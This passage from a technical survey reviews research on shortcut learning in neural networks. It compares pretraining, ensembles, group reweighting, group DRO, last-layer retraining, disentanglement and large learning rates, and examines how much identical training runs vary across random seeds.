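Waterbirds exaggerates the benefit of pretraining because ImageNet contains many birds. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% when researchers fitted only a new last layer, and fine-tuning the whole network first raised this only to 92.9%. A high score on this benchmark may therefore reflect bird features learned in pretraining rather than an architecture that resists shortcuts.

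Pretraining and model size also matter when the data changes more broadly. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection...* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 pretrained models on shifts such as from photographs to drawings. On one benchmark, ResNet-50 scored 62.7% with ordinary training and 64.7% with the best specialised algorithm. A large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 87.4% with ordinary training. The transformer differed in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which of these raised the score.

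### What the comparisons hold fixed

| Comparison | Pretraining data | Pretraining recipe | Size | Runs per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Same | Different | Different | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Different | Similar | 16 |
| Le and colleagues | Same | Different | Different | 5 |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | Same | Different | Different | 5 |

None of these isolates architecture completely. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but the gap between ViT-S and DeiT3-S shows how much the training recipe can matter. Their 16 runs also measure only variation in fine-tuning, since every run of a given network started from the same pretrained weights. Repeating the pretraining might have produced better or worse weights, and more fine-tuning runs would not reveal that.

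A cleaner test would pretrain each architecture several times on the same images with the same training recipe, although that recipe may suit one architecture better than another.

Recent work has the same difficulty. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that common model families differ in pretraining scale as well as design, and looks for patterns within families instead of ranking the families. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% across two tasks and four pretrained networks. All five seeds gave identical results for ordinary training, presumably because the study refitted only the last layer, so these results don't show how much fully trained networks would vary between seeds.

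### Capacity and ensembles

Small networks trained from scratch avoid the problem of pretraining. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed black handwritten digits on photographs. Each digit had its own set of photographs, so the background alone predicted the label in training. Hidayat trained LeNet, a convolutional network with 62,000 weights, and tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

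One test used new backgrounds. The other used the training backgrounds but paired them with the wrong digits.

| Backgrounds per digit | Test | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | Mismatched backgrounds | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | Mismatched backgrounds | 71.3% | 88.4% |

Each figure averages 20 runs, with four sets of starting weights for each of five generated datasets. The 95% interval for the gain was 12 to 31 points on new backgrounds and 8 to 27 points with eight mismatched backgrounds. With the mismatched backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's usual digit also fell, from 26.9% to 16.3%.

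Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes. The gain with four mismatched backgrounds was probably small because most of the networks had learned the same shortcut and made the same mistakes. A new background isn't associated with any particular digit, so the networks' errors may vary more and partly cancel out.

The result also depended on the loss function. These networks minimised squared error, while most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. With cross-entropy, the largest gain on mismatched backgrounds was only 5.3 points.

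One larger network can be more accurate than a small ensemble with about as many weights. Hidayat compared an ensemble of two 16-layer Wide ResNets, with 349,000 weights in total, to a single 28-layer Wide ResNet with 369,000. With 16 mismatched backgrounds per digit, the single network was 25.4 points more accurate (95% interval: 7 to 43).

Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds and so keep relying on the shortcut for longer as the number of backgrounds grows. With eight mismatched backgrounds per digit, LeNet scored 71.3% and the 16-layer Wide ResNet scored 13.0%. But the 28-layer version, which has about twice as many weights, scored 26.6%, so capacity cannot fully explain the results. LeNet and the Wide ResNets also differ in design, and the same training settings may not have suited both. Hidayat planned ten runs for each Wide ResNet figure but excluded those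 that had not learned the training task well, which could also have affected the comparison.

### Directing a network's attention

If people know which parts of a picture matter, they can mask the rest so that the network can't use it, but every new picture then has to be masked too. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, avoided this by using masks only during training.

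One study fine-tuned large pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A small separate network, trained on human annotations, produced a mask of the robot and the objects relevant to the task. During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalised the robot model when its attention did not match the mask. In use, the model received ordinary, unmasked images.

The researchers tested four models on eight simulated tasks, with and without unfamiliar objects on the table. The masks raised π0.5's average success from 41% to 71% with the unfamiliar objects and from 83% to 88% without them. The other three models also improved on every task with unfamiliar objects.

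A physical robot attempted each of five tasks 30 times in altered scenes. Successes rose from 40 to 80 out of 150, although the gain in folding cloth, from 14 to 17 out of 30, could easily be chance. Architecture and pretraining were the same within each comparison, so neither can explain the gains. But repeated attempts by a trained robot do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

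In familiar scenes, the overlap between π0.5's attention and human-drawn masks also rose, from 0.17 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rise is weaker evidence than the success rates, because the extra loss rewarded the model for matching similar masks. The method depends on people's judgement of what is relevant, and Sun and colleagues warn that it may fail when relevance is ambiguous or other objects block the view.

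## Do other changes to training work better than augmentation?

Augmentation changes the training examples, while other methods keep the same examples and change how much each one counts, which layers are trained on them, or how large each training step is. Most of these methods require someone to label the shortcut.

| Measure | What it changes | Shortcut labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|
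| Group balancing | The weight of each example | All examples |
| Group DRO | The group that training concentrates on | All examples |
| Last-layer retraining | The final layer only | A small balanced set |
| Disentanglement | The internal representation | All examples |
| Larger learning rate | The size of each training step | None |

Researchers usually need more labels to choose the settings, because ordinary accuracy on validation data (examples held back from training) favors models that use the shortcut.

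### How the alternatives work

Group balancing gives every combination of label and shortcut the same total weight. One way is to multiply each example's loss by $N/n_g$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86, and each of the 3,498 landbirds on land gets 1.4. Resampling has the same effect on average, because it draws each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. The background then no longer predicts the label, as with targeted augmentation. But the network trains on the same 56 pictures repeatedly and can memorise them.

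Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(y,f(x))\right].$$

Here $f$ is the network, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximum selects the group with the highest average loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that this is the same as minimizing the loss on the worst possible mix of groups. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses so far, which is more stable than switching between groups.

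Group DRO has little effect once a network has memorised the rare examples, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, to prioritise small groups.

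Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses balanced examples, ideally ones that the network has not seen before. Izmailov and colleagues used it to find out what a network had learned. The method is based on the assumption that the earlier layers already represent the core feature and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

Disentanglement splits the network's internal representation into two parts, $z_1$ for the label and $z_2$ for the shortcut. Each part feeds its own classifier, and training minimises

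$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average loss of the two classifiers, $D$ measures the statistical dependence between the parts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, adversarial training, uses a single representation. One classifier tries to predict the shortcut from it, while the earlier layers learn to make that classifier fail.

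### Eight exceptions to learn from

Most tests of these methods use datasets with dozens or hundreds of exceptions to the shortcut. At TU Berlin, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens with far fewer. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
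| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of pictures in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and matched the label in 98% of pictures in the other. Each rare group had eight training and two validation pictures. Follicles was less extreme, with 93 training pictures in its smallest group.

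For each of the nine versions, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and then tried to correct it with five methods, including DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Both ClArC methods compare pictures of the same class with and without the shortcut to find a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to it. P-ClArC then removes that direction from every picture's representation. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how much a small move in that direction changes the output.

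The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), first uses an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the right answer has changed too. If the generator has only darkened the watermark on an unsmiling face, the right answer is still "not smiling", so CFKD adds the picture to the training set with that label. If the generator has added a smile, CFKD discards the picture. The network then trains on the enlarged set.

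The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, with each group weighted equally. Methods that need shortcut labels were given correct ones. The last two rows are averages over the nine versions.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
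| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
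| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Average worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions and second on two, so Delzer and Bender call it the most consistent method. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and they could not explain why. Its lead over RR-ClArC is much less clear in worst-group accuracy, where each method did better on four versions and they tied on Follicles.

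CFKD is itself a form of targeted augmentation, in which the network's mistakes determine the edits. Both CFKD and DFR retrained only the last layer here. On symmetric Squares, DFR reached 52.1% with 32 balanced pictures from the original training set, while CFKD reached 94.5% with generated ones. The earlier layers must therefore have represented the core feature well enough, and DFR lacked suitable examples. The network already classified nearly all of DFR's 32 pictures correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came a close second.

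The comparison favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and it brought in knowledge that the other methods did not have. DFR had no unseen data to retrain on, and group DRO started from a network that had already memorised most of the exceptions. Bender also led the team that introduced CFKD in 2023. CFKD needs no shortcut labels, but with four altered versions of each picture, a human expert would have to judge about 4,000 images per dataset.

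### Choosing settings with two validation pictures

If a rare group has two validation pictures, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one picture changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. A network that classifies 40% of the rare group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both pictures right, if its errors are independent. If researchers try dozens of settings, several poor ones may get both pictures right by luck.

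The settings that scored best on the validation data were not always best on the test data. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation data when applied after the first layer, but best on the test data when applied at the sixth. On Follicles, a different way of calculating the shortcut's direction would have raised its test score from 76.6% to 81.1%, but that option scored lower on the validation data. RR-ClArC had the most settings to tune, and small changes to them could cause large changes in accuracy. Group DRO and DFR had few settings, so there were fewer chances to pick a bad one by luck.

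Delzer and Bender also repeated the corrections with shortcut labels from SpRAy, a method that groups pictures by which parts influenced the network's prediction. Even with a person picking the groups by eye, SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On Squares its labels were almost perfect, so the results should have barely changed, but RR-ClArC rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one.

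Those shifts of seven and nine points give a rough idea of how much the scores can vary arbitrarily, and many of the gaps in the table are smaller. The study doesn't report the spread between runs, and it used only one starting network per version, so another seed might have changed the order. CFKD leads every other method on symmetric Squares, and DFR on average, by about 15 points or more. Those leads are more convincing than its five-point average lead over RR-ClArC. Delzer and Bender themselves advise reading the results as trends, not as a definitive ranking.

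### Separating features in medical images

When exceptions are less scarce, simple resampling can be hard to beat. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared it with disentanglement on three tasks: telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the shortcut; detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut; and detecting drusen (small deposits under the retina) in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

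The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC on test images where the correlation was reversed, so the shortcut was wrong 95% of the time. Figures are means and standard deviations over five cross-validation runs. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence between the parts of the representation.

| Training | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
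|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 ± 3% | 46 ± 4% | 74 ± 15% |
| Resampling | 97 ± 0% | 84 ± 5% | 90 ± 9% |
| Adversarial training | 96 ± 1% | 64 ± 4% | 93 ± 5% |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1% | 49 ± 9% | 88 ± 5% |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 98 ± 0% | 85 ± 4% | 98 ± 0% |
| Mutual information | 98 ± 1% | 85 ± 3% | 97 ± 1% |
| Mutual information and resampling | 97 ± 1% | 84 ± 3% | 97 ± 2% |

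On the X-rays, resampling alone raised the AUC by 38 points, and adding distance correlation raised it by only one more. On the retinal scans, the combination appeared to help more, with a gain of eight points over resampling alone, but the results for resampling varied widely between runs. Müller and Berens recommend the combination as the most robust choice overall, although most of the accuracy gain came from resampling.

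The combination hid the shortcut much better than resampling did. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could predict the shortcut from $z_1$, the part of the representation meant for the label. On the X-rays, it was right 67% of the time after resampling and 54% after the combination, where guessing would score 50%. On the retinal scans, the figures were 80% and 55%. The similar AUCs on the X-rays suggest that a network can encode a shortcut without relying on it much, as Korakakis and colleagues also found with text.

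Distance correlation on its own did little for the X-rays, perhaps because it requires two parts of a representation to predict the label and the shortcut well while staying uncorrelated with each other. These requirements conflict when the label and shortcut are strongly correlated. Resampling removes that correlation, and with it the conflict. Mutual information worked well without resampling but was slow. On the digits, it took 501 minutes to train, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with resampling and one minute for resampling alone.

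Every method's benefit also depended on the strength of the shortcut. On the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training when the correlation was 85% or lower, but at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. A comparison of methods at one strength may therefore be a poor guide to how they compare at another.

### Larger learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that raising it reduces reliance on shortcuts without needing shortcut labels. The effect appeared in networks of several types and sizes, on artificial datasets such as coloured digits, and on CelebA and Waterbirds. Most results are averages over at least three random seeds.

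Their explanation is that early in training, a network has learned the easy shortcut but not the core feature, so it gets typical examples right and exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes its weights grow quickly, which makes all its answers more confident. This leaves almost no loss on the typical examples and a large loss on the exceptions.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network scores the label suggested by the shortcut $m$ higher than the other label. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ on a typical example and $\log(1+e^{m})$ on an exception. If exceptions make up 2.5% of the data, they contribute about 10% of the total loss when $m$ is 1, and 95% when $m$ is 5. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, much as if someone had balanced the groups. In experiments with ResNet-18, accuracy on balanced test data was closely related to the highest share of the loss that exceptions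 contributed during training.

Raising the learning rate can improve accuracy a lot when the shortcut is strong. ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from roughly 70% to 90% on coloured digits depending on the learning rate, but only from about 62.5% to 64% on ordinary ImageNet. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high, and Barsbey and colleagues left out rates that caused training to fail or accuracy to collapse.

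The researchers compared learning rates with other general settings, including batch size, penalties on large weights and alternative loss functions. A large learning rate did as well as or better than the other settings at combining accuracy, use of the core feature and compressibility (how much of the network one can remove without losing accuracy). They did not compare large learning rates with augmentation, so it is unclear which reduces reliance on shortcuts more. Since the two don't conflict, a developer could use both.

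### Why rankings do not carry over

In SubpopBench, the largest comparison of methods, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Besides shortcuts, the datasets contained rare features, rare classes, and features that never appeared in training. The methods improved accuracy in the worst group for some of these problems but not others. Improving worst-group accuracy could also worsen other measures, such as the precision of the worst class.

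Bell and colleagues used the published results to check whether the same methods do well on different benchmarks. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, and across all methods, scores on the two were negatively correlated. Even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, which both contain a strong shortcut, were only mildly correlated.

DFR's fall on NICO++ may be because the method depends on a balanced set of examples and, as in the TU Berlin study, had few to build one from. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, such as grass or dim light, which makes 360 groups. The largest has 811 training pictures and the smallest has none. Yang and colleagues also list NICO++ under the other three problems but not under shortcuts.

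To decide which benchmarks are good tests of methods against shortcuts, Bell and colleagues propose three requirements:

- **Ordinary training must fail.** Its accuracy should differ between groups, which they measure by the standard deviation across groups.
- **The benchmark must separate methods.** Worst-group accuracy should vary from method to method, which they also measure by a standard deviation.
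- **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar difficulty should rank methods similarly.

The third requirement needs a measure of that difficulty. This is the purpose of the log ratio described earlier, which they call $K$:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and correct labels in the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model from ordinary training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is one trained with balanced group weights. A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels much more probable. As expected, $K$ fell when the researchers added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which made the shortcut less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds. For each benchmark, they then measured how quickly agreement with other benchmarks fell as the difference in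 $K$ grew. A faster fall, which one would expect from a valid benchmark, gives a higher score.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | CBLoss |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT |
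| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Group DRO |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests because ordinary training, like most methods, does about equally well on every group. MultiNLI fails only the third. Each row has a different best method, and even on Waterbirds the best method was DFR in the published results but LISA in Bell and colleagues' own table.

They suggest that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and use the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. In six of eight tests, this beat choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but always by less than 2.5 points. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 72.3%. Calculating $K$ also requires shortcut labels, so this approach can't help with an unknown shortcut.

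The same results allow a rough comparison of augmentation with balancing. LISA is a form of augmentation that blends pairs of training examples chosen by their labels and groups. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for reweighting, 85.6% for resampling and 84.8% for group DRO. With three seeds per method, differences this small are weak evidence about which method is best. Plain resampling came first on average across the valid benchmarks.

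### Tuning ordinary training

A method's apparent gain over ordinary training also depends on how well the researchers tuned the ordinary training. Bell and colleagues cite two studies that found ordinary training surprisingly robust after enough tuning: one by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz in 2020, and *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023). Delzer and Bender note that ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods in some independent comparisons.

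The learning-rate results show that if researchers compare a new method with ordinary training at a low learning rate, they may credit the method with a gain that a higher rate would have produced by itself. The criterion for choosing a model matters too. The TU Berlin study chose the uncorrected networks by ordinary validation accuracy, but used accuracy averaged over groups to choose the models for DFR, group DRO and the two ClArC methods. Some of these methods' gain could therefore come from the choice of model rather than the correction.

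A fairer comparison gives each method the same number of tuning trials and the same criterion for choosing a model. For SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then trained the best combination with three random seeds. They also found that choosing models by accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well. This criterion needs only class labels, so a developer can use it to tune ordinary training even when nobody has identified the shortcut.

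Baseline accuracy can differ between studies by as much as the gains reported for some methods. With ordinary training, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% in Sagawa et al., 63% in Le et al. and 68.8% in Izmailov et al. A new method that reached 67% would be 7 points above the first baseline but 1.8 points below the last.

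## How much do identical training runs differ?

The three Waterbirds baselines came from studies with different settings, but even runs with the same settings give different results. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. On ImageNet, 50 runs of a pretrained ResNet-50 ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely treat a half-point gain on ImageNet as significant.

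Those networks were tested on pictures much like their training pictures. When a shortcut doesn't work on the test data, identical training runs can differ by tens of points.

### What changes from run to run

The seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples, the augmentation and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step. Runs with the same seed can still differ because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order and round the total differently. Separately, scores can fluctuate between copies of a single network saved at different points in training.

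Earlier studies disagreed about which source of variation matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, used separate random seeds for the starting weights, data order and augmentation, and varied them one at a time on CIFAR-10. After 64 passes through the data, varying any one source produced about as much variation in test accuracy as varying all three. The standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything did.

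Jordan then multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Augmentation changes the first batch of pictures, so giving an augmented run and an ordinary run the same seed does little to cancel out chance in long training.

Augmentation can also change how much runs vary. Jordan removed either the augmentation or 80% of the training data. Average accuracy fell to about 87.5% in both cases, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with less data. In Xing and colleagues' X-ray experiment, adding images with the view switched sharply reduced the spread between runs.

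### Why shortcut tests vary more

Suppose mismatched pictures make up 1% of a dataset. Two networks do equally well on the other 99%, but one classifies 90% of the mismatched pictures correctly and the other 40%. Their overall accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, so ordinary training and testing barely distinguish them. In a 2022 paper, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that models can satisfy the training objective equally well and still behave differently out of distribution.

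The simplest case is a linear classifier with a feature that is always zero in the training data. Without a penalty on large weights, training never changes that feature's weight, so it keeps its random starting value. That value affects predictions only when the feature is nonzero in the test data. Jordan cites Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who found a similar dependence on starting weights in logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

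An early demonstration with real text used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier differed.

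On ordinary sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. HANS, a second test, contains pairs whose shared words can be misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

The variation was concentrated in one of HANS's six main categories, and results on the other five were reasonably consistent. In that category, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first in a different arrangement but does not follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, while guessing would score 50%. So most of the models relied on shared words to a degree that depended on the seed.

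### Recent evidence from speech

The same pattern appears in much newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with two billion weights on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Across six seeds, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) varied by 0.04 points on other audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

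Error rates can vary more on harder recordings, so the researchers also divided each standard deviation by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% for easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% for difficult ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. Difficulty explains part of the increase, but the kind of recording appears to explain more. A version of the model with eight billion weights varied by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice, across only three seeds.

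All the runs started from identical weights, so the possible causes of their differences are data order, dropout and hardware. Turning off dropout reduced the standard deviation of the study's main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, to 78% of its original value. Data order probably explains most of the variation that remained, but the researchers did not control the hardware's rounding.

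To put the seed's effect in context, the researchers also varied how heavily the model compressed the audio, which they expected to affect such gaps. Across nine runs, with three seeds at each of three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%. If they had trained only one model at each level, the differences in that gap would mostly have reflected the seed. Compression mattered more than the seed for the gaps between age groups and between men and women.

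The seed mattered less when the training data was more varied. With 960 hours of recordings, including more difficult ones, the seed had a larger effect than compression on 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. Adding only more clean recordings, from 100 to 460 hours, increased the spread between seeds by 37%. Training for three passes instead of one did not reduce the seed's effect either.

Ginjala and colleagues did not identify a shortcut, so their results show how much performance on unfamiliar speech can vary but not which features were responsible. A similar caution applies to Le and Cao's *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, then counted how many of 100 test images each network would provably classify the same way after any sufficiently small change to the pixels. The standard deviation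 across networks was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 for this measure. The accuracies were similar partly because training stopped when a network reached 99.4%, but the results still show that networks with almost the same accuracy can differ widely on another measure.

### When results fall into two clusters

A mean and standard deviation describe runs well when most results lie near the middle, but sometimes none do. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. They took a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images, fine-tuned it on pairs of squiggles, and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

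Four of the five seeds reached nearly 100% accuracy on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, and the fifth did substantially worse on all three. With a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, three seeds scored above 80% and two scored much lower. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples. No other combination of network and training set produced a gap between seeds on all three tests, although some did on one or two.

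Summary statistics can misrepresent a set of runs when one of them fails. Suppose four runs score 98% and one scores 60%. The mean is 90.4% and the standard deviation is 17 points, but no run scored near 90%, and one standard deviation above the mean is an impossible 107%. The median is 98%, which hides the failure. Tartaglini and colleagues report the median, so they also plot every seed separately.

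Small comparisons are especially unreliable when some runs fail. Suppose one run in five fails on average. Three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, and even ten will all succeed 11% of the time. If two researchers each train three networks in exactly the same way, there is a 50% chance that only one of them will see any failures. With the scores above, their averages would then differ by at least 12.7 points.

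Augmentation might also make failures rarer without improving the successful runs. The share of failed runs would then be more informative than the average score, but estimating it takes many runs. With one failure in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 72%.

The 100 BERT models may also form two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used sentence structure with some success and another that largely ignored word order and failed badly. It cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the two groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Longer training alone is unlikely to move a network from one basin to the other.

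### Where the seed matters little

Training runs do not always vary widely in accuracy when the data change. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, studied predictions from tables such as surveys and medical records. They trained five kinds of model on three datasets, repeating both the search for good settings and the training with three seeds. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy over the three seeds, in percentage points, first for in-distribution data and then for out-of-distribution data.

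| Model | College completion | Food stamps | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.4, 1.7 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Simple neural network | 0.4, 1.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.8, 2.9 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.6, 1.0 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the seed made minimal difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for different seeds nearly always overlapped. Overlap is a lenient test for the college data, where the out-of-distribution intervals were about four points wide. Results varied more out of distribution than in distribution in 11 of the 15 cases, but the largest range was 2.9 points, far less than in the BERT experiment.

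One likely reason is that three of the five models combine decision trees, which have no random starting weights. The datasets were also not designed to make a shortcut fail. Across the benchmark, the loss of accuracy was closely related to how much the proportion of positive labels (for example, the share of people with hypertension) changed. These results are therefore weak evidence that seeds matter little in tests of shortcuts.

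### Lucky seeds

If one run scores higher than another, the network may really be better, or it may just happen to do well on those particular test examples. To find out which, Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. Average accuracy on the full test set was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. But the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second half, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

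This is because a network's mistakes on different pictures were almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of networks classified one test picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If success on one had no bearing on success on the other, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A network's score is therefore like the number of heads from tossing thousands of differently weighted coins, where a high total on one set of coins does not predict a high total on another.

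If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify picture $i$, and there are $n$ pictures, independent mistakes give the test error a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For these networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Any variance beyond the prediction comes from real differences between networks that would remain even with unlimited test pictures. Jordan estimates that these differences had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

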